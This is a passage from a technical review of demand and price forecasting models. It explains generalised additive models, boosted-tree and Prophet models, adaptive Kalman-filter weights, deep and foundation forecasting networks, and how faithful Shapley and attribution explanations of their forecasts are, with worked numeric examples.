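Here $x_{t,j}$ is input $j$ at time $t$, and each $f_j$ is a *shape function*, a curve that gives that input's contribution at each of its values. The link function $g$ adapts the model to targets such as probabilities. Demand forecasters usually leave it out, so the forecast is the sum of the contributions. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear regression.

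Suppose a region uses 60 gigawatts at 5 °C, 50 at 15 °C and 60 at 25 °C. The least-squares line through these points is flat, at 56.7 gigawatts, while the curve $50 + 0.1\,(T-15)^2$ fits all three exactly. A plot of the curve also shows that one more degree of cold adds 0.3 gigawatts at 14 °C and about 2 gigawatts at 5 °C. But infinitely many other curves pass through the same three points, so a GAM needs a rule for choosing among them.

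### Splines and the smoothing parameter

Most GAM software builds a shape function from a *spline basis*, a fixed set of simple, smooth functions $B_{j,1},\dots,B_{j,m_j}$, and estimates how much of each to use:

$$f_j(x) = \beta_{j,1}B_{j,1}(x) + \beta_{j,2}B_{j,2}(x) + \dots + \beta_{j,m_j}B_{j,m_j}(x)$$

The forecast is curved in temperature but linear in the coefficients $\beta_{j,k}$, which is why Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, describe a GAM as an over-parameterised linear model. To keep the many coefficients from fitting noise, the software minimises a penalised sum of squares:

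$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x_{t,j})\Big)^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{D}\lambda_j \int f_j''(x)^2\,dx$$

The second derivative $f_j''$ measures how quickly the slope changes and is zero for a straight line. When the smoothing parameter $\lambda_j$ is zero, the curve bends towards every observation. As $\lambda_j$ grows, the curve approaches a straight line.

In the three-point example, suppose the curve must be a parabola centred on 15 °C, and the integral runs from 5 to 25 °C. With $\lambda = 0$, the parabola rises by 10 gigawatts from its centre to each end. With $\lambda \approx 83$, it rises by only 5 gigawatts and misses the three values by 1.7, 3.3 and 1.7. With a very large $\lambda$, it is the flat line again. The *effective degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of parameters that the penalised fit uses, fall from 2 to 1.5 to 1. Increasing the smoothing parameter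 therefore reduces estimation error but increases approximation error, and this tradeoff is set separately for each input.

The software chooses each $\lambda_j$ from the data, for instance by generalised cross-validation, which approximates the error on observations left out of the fit. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, use a common variant, the P-spline, which penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients instead of the second derivative. For the time of year, they also penalise differences between the last coefficients and the first, so that the curve runs smoothly from 31 December into 1 January. Fitting their model to several years of hourly data takes a few seconds.

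### How time enters

The additive equation takes no account of the order of the observations, so the modeller has to bring time in through the inputs. Lambert, Hamrouche and de Vilmarest (2023), in *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*, forecast demand at 1,344 French substations with an equation that shows most of the usual devices. Slightly condensed, it is

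$$\begin{aligned} y_t ={}& \alpha_{\text{day type}} + \beta_{\text{holiday}} + f_{\text{working or not}}(\text{time of year}) + f_3(t) \\ &+ f_4(\text{temp}) + f_5(\text{temp}_{0.95}) + f_6(\text{temp}_{0.99}) + f_7(\text{min},\text{max}) \\ &+ \gamma_1\, y_{\text{2 days ago}} + \gamma_2\, y_{\text{1 week ago}} + \varepsilon_t \end{aligned}$$

The first line contains the calendar and the trend. Each type of day has its own constant, and the time of year has one curve for working days and another for the rest. The second line contains the weather. Buildings warm up and cool down slowly, so the equation includes two running averages of temperature as well as the current temperature. The first average multiplies its previous value by 0.95 and adds 0.05 times the latest temperature. With half-hourly steps, half its weight falls on the last seven hours. The second uses 0.99 instead of 0.95, so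 half its weight falls on the last day and a half.

The third line contains lagged demand. The most recent lag is two days because the operator's data arrive late. With these terms, as in a lagged-target ARIMAX model, the temperature curves no longer show the full effect of a cold week.

Holidays need more care because each comes only once a year. Zimmermann and Ziel model them with curves that run from noon the day before to noon the day after. For holidays with a fixed date, they multiply the curve by a factor that is zero on Sundays and close to one in midweek, because businesses already closed on a Sunday don't change their schedule for Labour Day. This assumption about people's behaviour is explicit in the equation, so readers can check it.

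### When inputs interact

A sum of single-input curves cannot represent an interaction. Suppose demand is 60 gigawatts on cold weekdays and 50 on warm weekdays and all weekends. The least-squares additive fit starts from 52.5, the mean of the four combinations of temperature and day type. It adds 2.5 for cold days or subtracts 2.5 for warm ones, then adds 2.5 for weekdays or subtracts 2.5 for weekends.

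| | Actual | Additive fit | Actual minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weekday | 60 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| Cold weekend | 50 | 52.5 | −2.5 |
| Warm weekday | 50 | 52.5 | −2.5 |
| Warm weekend | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

Every cell is wrong by 2.5. A pairwise term $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$ with the four values in the last column removes the errors.

A simpler equation gives the same forecasts: 50, plus 10 on cold weekdays, with no separate effects of cold or weekday. Cold adds 5 gigawatts on average in the first equation, but has an effect only on weekdays in the second. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that pairwise terms can absorb single-input effects in this way, and that a common remedy is to make every term average zero over each of its inputs. This selects the first equation, but the average depends on how often each case occurs. With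 five weekdays for every two weekend days, the average effect of cold is 7.1 gigawatts, not 5. The single-input curve of an interacting variable should therefore always be shown with its heat maps.

Interactions among three inputs are harder to include and interpret than interactions between two. If demand rises only on cold weekday evenings, pairwise terms cannot reproduce that pattern exactly. Zimmermann and Ziel's surface for hour of the day and time of year combines 8 basis functions with 12, which makes 96 coefficients. Adding a temperature input with 6 basis functions would make 576, and a single heat map could not show the result.

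Demand forecasters often avoid the problem by fitting a separate model for each time of day, as LEAR does for prices. Lambert and colleagues fit 48 models for each substation. A pairwise term in one of these models is in effect a three-way interaction with the time of day. But inspecting all seven shape functions at all times of day requires reading 336 plots for each substation.

### Boosted trees and Prophet

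The explainable boosting machine, the strongest interpretable model for regression in the tabular benchmarks, builds its shape functions from small decision trees. As Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*, the algorithm fits a shallow tree that may split only on the first input, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's shape function, and recomputes the errors. It then does the same for each remaining input in turn before returning to the first. Each tree can use only one input, so this stage cannot model interactions, as *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains.

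The fraction is small so that the order of the inputs hardly matters. At 0.01, the value Nori and colleagues recommend for the best accuracy, each pass removes 1% of what remains of a pattern that the tree captures fully, so 100 passes remove 63% of the pattern and 500 passes remove more than 99%. If two inputs are identical, each is assigned about half the effect, whereas a single large step would assign all of it to the first.

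The algorithm then uses a method called FAST, which keeps the single-input curves and adds the pairwise terms that most reduce the remaining error. With 18 inputs, there are 153 candidate pairs. The software can also add three-way terms but, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), does not draw them in its global explanations.

The summed trees form a step function, which the software stores as a table. To make a forecast, it looks up one value per term and adds them. Steps suit sudden changes, such as a cheaper tariff that starts at 10 p.m., which a smooth spline would round off, but some small steps may be only noise. The user has to supply the lags and calendar variables as columns, because the algorithm treats the rows as unordered.

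Prophet, a forecasting tool that Facebook released for business analysts, is an additive model whose only input in its basic form is time. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, write it as

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

The trend $g$ usually consists of straight segments that join at changepoints. A LASSO-like penalty shrinks most slope changes to nearly or exactly zero. The seasonal part $s$ is a sum of sine and cosine waves, by default ten sine-cosine pairs for the yearly cycle and three for the weekly cycle. The holiday part $h$ adds a number for each holiday on the analyst's list. An analyst can plot the three parts separately and correct them, for example by entering the date of a product launch as a changepoint.

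Taylor and Letham call Prophet's approach curve-fitting, because it doesn't model how each value depends on earlier ones. If yesterday's sales were far above the forecast, Prophet's forecast for tomorrow hardly changes, whereas an ARIMA model would carry part of the error forward. In their paper, Prophet had lower errors than four automatic methods on a time series of events created on Facebook. This evidence is weak because it comes from one series and the automatic ARIMA model in the comparison captured no seasonality.

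### Curves that cannot be told apart

Correlated inputs made LEAR's coefficients unstable, and GAMs have a more general form of the same problem. *Concurvity* means that some combination of curves, not all zero, cancels out over the data:

$$c_0 + h_1(x_{t,1}) + h_2(x_{t,2}) + \dots + h_D(x_{t,D}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

If a set of curves, one for each predictor, sums to zero at every observation, adding any multiple of them to the fitted curves leaves every fitted value unchanged but can change the plots completely. In practice the sum is only close to zero, so one set of fitted curves fits best, but only slightly better than some very different sets.

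*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) shows this with NeuralProphet, a successor of Prophet, on an artificial series with a daily and a weekly pattern. Wave 7 in a weekly curve completes one cycle a day, as does wave 1 in a daily curve. The default settings, with six waves for the day and three for the week, avoid the overlap but fit poorly. With 400 waves in each curve, 57 of the daily waves match weekly ones. The model then fits well, but its plots show large daily and weekly swings that cancel each other. A daily curve that adds 100 every evening and a weekly curve that subtracts 97 at the same time give the same forecast as a single effect of 3.

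Checking the inputs for correlation can miss such cases. In another test, one input was a random number $Z$ and the other its absolute value $|Z|$. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but their contributions, given by the fitted curves, had a correlation of 0.92. Siems and colleagues add a penalty on the average correlation between contributions, which reduced the correlation in this test to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

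Zhang and colleagues argue that separate curves may not be the right ones. If two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model select one arbitrarily. They also generated data in which three inputs directly affect the target, then replaced one of the three with an input that has no direct effect. The error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between runs, yet the second model explains the data differently. They recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

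Concurvity does little harm to forecast accuracy while the inputs keep moving together, but it matters when they separate. If every January in the training data was cold, a GAM may attribute much of the heating demand to the time-of-year curve, and its forecast for a mild January will then be too high. Concurvity also affects the substation equation above, where four terms depend on temperature. A reader should interpret those four terms together, as with LEAR's coefficients.

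Even a stable curve can look wrong to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) points out that the transparency of EBMs lets people see the explanation but does not guarantee that it agrees with what they know about the system.

### Errors that follow one another

The penalised criterion, like ordinary least squares, treats successive errors as unrelated. A GAM that ignores their autocorrelation loses accuracy at short horizons. For 2020, excluding the first lockdown, Lambert and colleagues measured mean absolute error as a percentage of mean demand. The error for the median substation was 8.34% without lagged demand, 6.50% with the two lags, and 5.73% when an ARIMA model of the errors replaced the lags.

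Adding an autoregression on the errors helps less as the forecast horizon grows, because today's error carries little information about next winter's. Zimmermann and Ziel forecast up to a year ahead for 24 European countries, and adding this autoregression reduced their mean absolute error, summed over countries, only from 16.87 to 16.77 gigawatts.

A forecast corrected for recent errors can still be read as a sum, with the correction as one extra term. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) adds a constant and a fraction of the last known error to a model of French national demand, both depending on the forecast horizon. The fraction matters most a few hours ahead. A reader can see how much the correction contributes, but not why demand was unexpectedly high.

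Autocorrelation can also distort the fitted curves. A run of positive errors looks like a bend, so the automatic choice of $\lambda_j$ tends to allow too much curvature, especially in the trend. A reader may then conclude that the trend in demand shifted when there were only a few unusual weeks.

### Beyond the observed range

The accuracy of a shape function at any input value depends on the data near that value, and outside the observed range the function is a guess. Tree-based shape functions stay constant there, while splines continue in a direction that depends on the few observations near the edge.

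Yang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting*, tested this in Henan province, China. They trained on data up to the end of June 2022 and examined 14 July, when the average surface temperature exceeded 40 °C. The curves of an EBM and a spline GAM stopped rising above 39 °C, although demand kept rising. The relative root mean squared error that day was 7.4% for the EBM, 8.1% for the spline model and 7.2% for the team's own GAM, which uses straight segments.

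The larger improvement came from editing. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to earlier days of extreme weather, which cut their model's error to 5.2% but made the temperature curve implausible at low temperatures. They then required the curve to rise between 0 and 25 °C, and the error fell to 4.8%, about a third below the EBM's. The test covers a single day, and they made the edits with hindsight, so the gain in routine use may be smaller. Still, readability helps to correct failures of extrapolation, because an engineer who sees a flat temperature curve above 39 °C knows it is wrong before the heat wave arrives.

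Time is an input whose future values always lie outside the observed range. Prophet extends the last slope of its trend, while Zimmermann and Ziel estimate the slow-moving level of demand from the errors of a first GAM and hold its last value for the whole year ahead. Neither method can predict a change of direction.

### Weights that adapt

Habits also change, and a GAM fitted only once becomes less accurate as they do. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the error of such models rose from about 1% to about 5% during the first weeks of the lockdown in March 2020. A few weeks of new data are too little to refit every curve, so the paper's *adaptive GAM* keeps the shape functions learned from historical data and updates only the weight on each one.

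The method first standardises each fitted effect by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It collects the results in a vector $\mathbf{f}(x_t) = (1, \bar f_1(x_{t,1}), \dots, \bar f_D(x_{t,D}))^\top$, and gives each element a weight that can drift:

$$y_t = \boldsymbol\theta_t^\top \mathbf{f}(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

$$\boldsymbol\theta_{t+1} = \boldsymbol\theta_t + \boldsymbol\eta_t, \qquad \boldsymbol\eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, Q)$$

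These are the state-space equations. The Kalman filter estimates the weights from them. After each observation it moves the weights in proportion to the forecast error:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_{t+1} = \hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_t + \frac{P_t\,\mathbf{f}(x_t)}{\mathbf{f}(x_t)^\top P_t\,\mathbf{f}(x_t) + \sigma^2}\,\big(y_t - \hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_t^\top \mathbf{f}(x_t)\big)$$

The matrix $P_t$ describes how uncertain the weights are. It shrinks with each observation and grows by $Q$ at each step.

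For example, a model might forecast demand as a fixed 50 gigawatts plus a single weighted temperature effect. The weight is 3, its uncertainty $P_t$ is 0.25 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. On a cold day the standardised effect is 2, so the forecast is 56. Actual demand is 52, so the forecast is 4 too high. The fraction in the update is 0.25 × 2 / (4 × 0.25 + 1) = 0.25, and the weight falls by 0.25 × 4 = 1, to 2. On the next equally cold day the forecast is 54. If the standardised effect had been only 0.1, the same error would have moved the weight by about 0.1, because a day when temperature hardly affects demand provides little evidence about the weight.

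$Q$ determines how fast the weights can change. If it is zero, the filter treats the weights as constant, and its estimates stabilize as data accumulate. A larger $Q$ lets the estimates follow recent changes but also makes them noisier. Obst and colleagues allowed one large jump on the day the lockdown began. De Vilmarest and colleagues let $Q$ itself change over time.

In Lambert and colleagues' data for 2021, the fixed GAM with lags had a median error of 7.87%, compared with 6.25% with adaptive weights and $Q = 0$. The GAM without lags but with ARIMA errors had a median error of 6.17%, so a simple correction for recent errors did about as well as the filter with $Q = 0$.

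The adaptive model remains inherently interpretable in the strict sense, because at any moment its forecast is exactly a weighted sum of known curves. A weight can stretch a curve, shrink it or turn it upside down, but cannot otherwise change its shape. If households start heating at 13 °C instead of 15 °C, no weight on the old curve can represent that. Obst and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting all the spline coefficients with a few steps of gradient descent, which allows new shapes but gives the reader new curves to check.

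The reasons for a change in weights are harder to identify than the weights themselves. In Lambert and colleagues' example from the first lockdown, the weights that changed most were those on the constant and the time-of-year curve for working days, although the lockdown did not change the seasons. The time-of-year curve varies little over eight weeks, so the filter can hardly distinguish it from a constant, and both weights change to fit the fall in demand. This is concurvity within a short window, even if the curves were easy to separate over the years of training data. Das and colleagues limit such overlap by letting each covariate appear only once in the equation. Where terms do overlap, a forecaster can still track their combined contribution from week to week, but should not take a change in one term's weight as evidence that its input caused the change in demand.

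## Deep forecasting networks and what can be explained about them

The builder of a GAM decides in advance which inputs get a curve and which pairs get a surface. With a deep network, these decisions are left to training. In general form, the network is a function

$$\hat{y}_{T+1:T+H} = f_\theta\,(y_{1:T},\; x_{1:T},\; z_{1:T+H})$$

A deep forecasting network receives the target's history $y$ up to the present, $T$, and returns forecasts for the next $H$ steps. In *$t_0$*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) distinguish past covariates $x$, such as the number of visitors to a shop, from known-future covariates $z$, such as holidays, whose values are available over the whole horizon. Training sets the network's weights $\theta$.

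Many networks return quantiles instead of a single value. Demand should stay below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten. To train the network to predict this quantile, the developer sets a penalty of 0.9 for every gigawatt by which actual demand exceeds the quantile and 0.1 for every gigawatt by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when the quantile lies above 90% of outcomes.

### Four designs

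A *multilayer perceptron* takes a row of numbers, as a regression does. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, use one whose inputs are those of LEAR plus four fuel and carbon prices, about 250 numbers in all. It has two hidden layers:

$$h_1 = g(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = g(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad \text{output} = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

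The function $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as $\max(0, \cdot)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $g$, the three steps would reduce to one linear equation. The network outputs four parameters of a probability distribution for each of the next day's 24 hours. It has about 0.4 million weights, while LEAR has about 250 coefficients for each hour.

The function $g$ also makes interactions possible. No sum of separate effects could fit the earlier example of demand on warm and cold nights (20 and 22 gigawatts) and evenings (30 and 36). With cold and evening coded as 0 or 1, one hidden unit supplies what is missing:

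$$\hat{y} = 20 + 2\,\text{cold} + 10\,\text{evening} + 4\max(0,\ \text{cold} + \text{evening} - 1)$$

A *recurrent network* processes the series one step at a time and carries a summary forward. In *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), the summary is a vector $h_t$:

$$h_t = h(h_{t-1},\, y_{t-1},\, x_t)$$

The running averages of temperature in the French substation model are a simple case of such a summary, but the modeller fixed their update rule, whereas DeepAR learns its rule from data. From $h_t$, DeepAR computes the mean and standard deviation of the next value or, for sales, the parameters of a count distribution. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random value from this distribution, treats it as the next observation and repeats. Many paths sampled this way give a distribution for any total, such as a week's sales, which can't be calculated from separate quantiles for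 each day.

*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) adds up forecasts from a sequence of blocks. Each block produces a forecast and a "backcast", its approximation of its input, and the next block receives only what the backcast missed. If the last four values are 10, 12, 14 and 17, the first block might return the backcast 10, 12, 14, 16 and the forecast 18, 20. The second block then receives 0, 0, 0, 1 and might forecast 0.5, 0.2, which makes the total forecast 18.5, 20.2.

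This sum resembles a GAM but is harder to interpret, because each partial forecast comes from several layers applied to a whole window and can depend on any combination of past values. In the generic version, Oreshkin and colleagues found no recognisable structure in the learned components. A second version restricts the components to trends and seasonal waves. The published results use the median of 180 networks, so there is no single set of components to inspect.

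A *patch-based transformer* cuts the series into short segments and lets each one draw on the others. It turns every patch into a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, and computes for patch $i$

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The *attention weights* $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. If the scaled products for three patches are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In an autoregression, the coefficient on last week's demand is the same in every forecast. Attention weights depend on the contents of the patches, so they change from one forecast to the next.

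Patches reduce the computation that attention requires. PatchTST, the model in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), uses patches of 16 steps that start every 8 steps, which turns 336 values into 42 patches. Attention then compares 1,764 pairs instead of 112,896. On a dataset of 862 road-traffic series, patching cut a training run from 10,040 seconds to 464.

### TimesFM-3 from input to output

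Google Research released the foundation model TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes its design, and *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) adds details from the model's configuration file. Suppose the grid operator gives the model 30 days of hourly demand readings (720 values).

The model first rescales the readings, because the same weights have to work for series of any scale. It then cuts them into patches of 32. The 720 readings fill only 22.5 patches, so the model adds 16 zeros at the start, marked as missing, to make 23. An input layer turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers.

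These vectors, with placeholders for the future, pass through 20 layers. Some layers apply attention along time, where a patch can use only itself and earlier patches. Others apply it across series, so that demand can use temperature if the operator supplies it. The model fills in all the placeholders in one pass. One output patch covers 64 hours, more than the 24 that the operator needs. The model predicts nine quantiles for each hour, from 10% to 90%, so the forecast for tomorrow is 216 numbers. The model converts these back to gigawatts, and the median is the point forecast.

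The downloaded model has 330,710,976 parameters. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that these parameters have no individual interpretation, so experiments like theirs can show what the model does but not why. The operator's linear equation has four coefficients, each of which can be explained in a sentence.

### What additive models cannot represent

Interactions among three or more inputs are the clearest case. The hidden unit $\max(0,\ \text{cold} + \text{weekday} + \text{evening} - 2)$ captures the rise in demand on cold weekday evenings that pairwise terms could not reproduce. A network can learn such a unit without anyone specifying it in advance. In a trained network, though, the pattern is usually spread over many units, none as easy to interpret as this one.

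Networks can also build their own features from raw history. The designers of the French substation model had to supply its running averages of temperature themselves. A network given hourly temperatures can form similar averages, or a feature nobody thought of, such as a run of hot nights.

Pretrained networks also use patterns learned from other datasets. One week of hourly data contains each hour of the week only once, so a model fitted to that week alone cannot tell a weekly cycle from chance. A model pretrained on thousands of series with weekly cycles can make a reasonable guess. Additive models can share curves across series too, but the modeller has to decide which curves the series have in common.

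None of this guarantees a better forecast, because higher estimation error can outweigh the gain.

### How covariates enter

A multilayer perceptron takes covariates as extra input columns. DeepAR takes them at every time step, so it needs their values over the whole forecast horizon. The original N-BEATS and PatchTST use only the target's history. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extends N-BEATS to covariates.

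At first, most foundation models also used only the target's history. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), some, such as the first Moirai, can use covariates only after further training on the task. Newer ones, including CITRAS-FM and TiRex-2, accept covariates directly. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tests these two alongside the last three models in this table.

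| Model | Parameters | Use of covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2 | 11 million | None |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 200 million | Through a separate linear regression |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | Past and known-future, through attention across series |
| t0-beta | 256 million | Past and known-future, through attention across series |
| TimesFM-3 | 330 million | Past and known-future, through attention across series |

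For TimesFM-2.5, the software regresses the model's past errors on the covariates and adds the result to the forecast. This regression has readable coefficients, but it cannot make the effect of temperature depend on recent demand.

Chronos-2 takes the covariates into the network itself (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). Its layers alternate between attention along time and attention across a group of related series, and a mask marks which future values are unknown. To train the model on dependencies between series, Ansari and colleagues generated artificial groups by mixing random series, some at the same time step and some with a delay. When the operator supplies demand and temperature, the model infers their relationship from the supplied history without changing any weights. This *in-context learning* makes explanation harder. Because the model estimates the effect of temperature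 on this region's demand anew for each forecast, an analyst cannot look up a fixed effect in the weights.

Known-future covariates are usually more useful than past-only ones. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, covariates raised the skill score of t0-alpha, a smaller relative of t0-beta, by 6.3 percentage points on tasks with known-future covariates and by 2.7 points on tasks with only past covariates. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are different.

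### Forecasting as a table

TabPFN is a model for tabular data, pretrained only on artificial tables. It receives rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new rows, again without changing its weights. *From Tables to Time* turns a time series into such a table. Each hour becomes a row with a running index, the year, sine and cosine values for eight calendar cycles, some cycles detected in the series, and any covariates known in advance. The resulting method, TabPFN-TS, has 11 million parameters and predicts the whole horizon in one pass.

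The table contains no lagged values, so TabPFN-TS, like Prophet, fits a pattern to time, although its pattern need not be additive. It also cannot continue a trend beyond the range of values observed, which is a serious limitation for a growing city. Users can add lags themselves. Lipiecki and Weron, for example, gave TabPFN the same lagged prices and forecasts they used for their multilayer perceptron, with 1,449 past days as examples.

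### Explaining a forecast afterwards

Attention weights show which patches the network drew on, but not whether a patch raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much. In the example above, if the value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 40, the contributions are 0.67, 0.49 and 3.6, so the patch with the smallest weight contributes most. After several layers, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a weight no longer refers to one stretch of time.

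A perturbation test changes an input and runs the model again. The operator could add one degree to tomorrow's temperature forecast and record the change in predicted demand. The answer is exact for that change on that day, but it may differ on another day or for a change of five degrees. The shape function of a GAM gives the answer for all temperatures, provided temperature doesn't interact with anything else.

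*Shapley values* combine many such tests. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Here the players are inputs and the payoff is the forecast. With $n$ inputs in a set $V$, and $f(S)$ the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ are available, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

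This is the average change in the forecast when input $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs. The values add up to the difference between the full forecast and the forecast without any inputs.

Suppose a network forecasts 60 gigawatts when it is given that tomorrow is both cold and a weekday, and 50 when it is given only one of these facts or neither. Cold adds nothing if it is added first and 10 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 5, and weekday has the same value. The explanation 50 + 5 + 5 = 60 correctly accounts for this forecast, but a reader who took it as a rule would expect 55 on a warm weekday, when the network forecasts 50. Like a GAM without pairwise terms, the explanation does not show that cold and weekday raise the forecast only in combination.

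The number of subsets in the formula doubles with every added input, so computing it for 720 hourly values is impractical unless the analyst groups them. Most models also cannot run with inputs missing. Analysts usually fill the gaps with values drawn from other days, which takes many more model runs and can produce impossible combinations, such as bright sunshine at midnight.

### A test on load forecasts

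Foundation models can avoid the second problem because they accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues (2026) used this flexibility to explain day-ahead forecasts by Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. The models forecast the hourly electricity demand of the German grid operator TransnetBW, with temperature, solar irradiance and an indicator for Sundays and public holidays as covariates. The test year ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

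Hertel and colleagues divided past demand into four periods. Together with the three covariates, these made seven groups of inputs and $2^7 = 128$ subsets. For each subset, they withheld the other groups by shortening the history, marking values as missing or leaving out a covariate. For the empty subset, they used average past demand as the forecast. One explanation took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS. The table gives each group's share of the total absolute Shapley values over the year.

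| Input group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Demand more than 4 weeks ago | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Demand 2 to 4 weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Demand 2 to 7 days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Demand on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Holiday | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Adding the covariates reduced the mean absolute error by 27% for Chronos-2 and 31.5% for TabPFN-TS, although they received only 11% and 13% of the attribution. Past demand receives most of the attribution because it establishes the usual daily pattern, while the covariates matter on days when demand departs from that pattern. A low share therefore does not mean that the operator could drop the variable. The weather data were reconstructions of actual conditions, so the gain would probably be smaller with real weather forecasts.

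The effects had plausible directions. Holidays lowered the forecast, mainly in the daytime, and less sunshine raised it, because rooftop solar panels then cover less of their owners' demand. Below 15 °C, both models responded to the change in temperature since the previous day. A regression with ARIMA errors responds similarly, because it subtracts the effect of yesterday's cold before carrying yesterday's demand forward.

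The two models reached similar accuracy in different ways. TabPFN-TS used the holiday indicator to lower its forecasts on Sundays and raise them on Mondays, while Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past demand. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, so an explanation of one accurate model may not hold for another.

The explanations also helped find a fault. On 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas period, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand. The holiday indicator raised the forecast, but the low demand of the previous day, a public holiday, lowered it. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding covariates for long weekends and school holidays. Yang and colleagues could correct their GAM by editing its temperature curve, but Chronos-2 has no such curve, so its users can only change the inputs or retrain the model.

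### Do the explanations match the model?

Agreement with expert knowledge is weak evidence that an explanation is right. An expert expects cold weather to raise demand, so an explanation that shows this will look convincing even if the network arrived at its forecast in some other way. The 128 subsets of inputs show how the forecast changes when information is missing, but not how the network combines the inputs when all of them are present. Different periods of past demand also carry much of the same information as each other, and the Shapley formula divides the credit among them even if the network doesn't rely on them all.

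*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that a list with one score per input cannot faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole, because it leaves out how the variables depend on each other over time. For example, yesterday's cold raises yesterday's demand, which raises today's forecast, but the list may credit yesterday's demand without showing that the cold increased it. LEAR's list of contributions would not meet this demanding standard either, but it is the model's actual calculation, while Shapley values are an attempt to explain a calculation that nobody can follow.

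Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that such claims can be tested. In a *deletion test*, the analyst removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the forecast changes more than it does after removing random inputs. *NVExplain* (2026) reports how often several methods passed a deletion test that replaced the top-ranked past values with the dataset's average. Integrated gradients is based on how sensitive the output is to each input, and TimeSHAP adapts Shapley values to sequences.

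| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 13.9% | 21.8% | 83.8% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0% | 15.6% | 76.1% | 44.4% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 64.8% |

Attention weights did worse than a random ranking on two of the four datasets. The other two methods did much better than random on all four, but neither was reliable on all of them, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

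Averages can also hide failures on single series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran deletion tests, and the reverse test of adding inputs back, on 30 series drawn at random from 174,685 series of grocery sales. On average, the explanations clearly beat a random ordering of the inputs. But in the deletion tests, the standard deviation of this advantage across series was about as large as its mean. If the advantages were normally distributed, the explanation would do worse than random for about one series in six. Such explanations could be reliable as a general description of the model and still mislead a retailer about a particular product.

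Passing a deletion test is only limited evidence that an explanation is correct. Replacing a week of demand with its average creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Deletion tests also check only the order of importance, not whether an input's effect has the right size or direction. Because these tests provide no true attribution for comparison, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) adds artificial data in which the important inputs are known, but acknowledges that the patterns in these data may favour its own method. An operator who needs to know how tomorrow's forecast depends on temperature can get a more direct answer by changing the temperature input over a realistic range and recording the forecasts.

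## Interpretable networks and hybrid models

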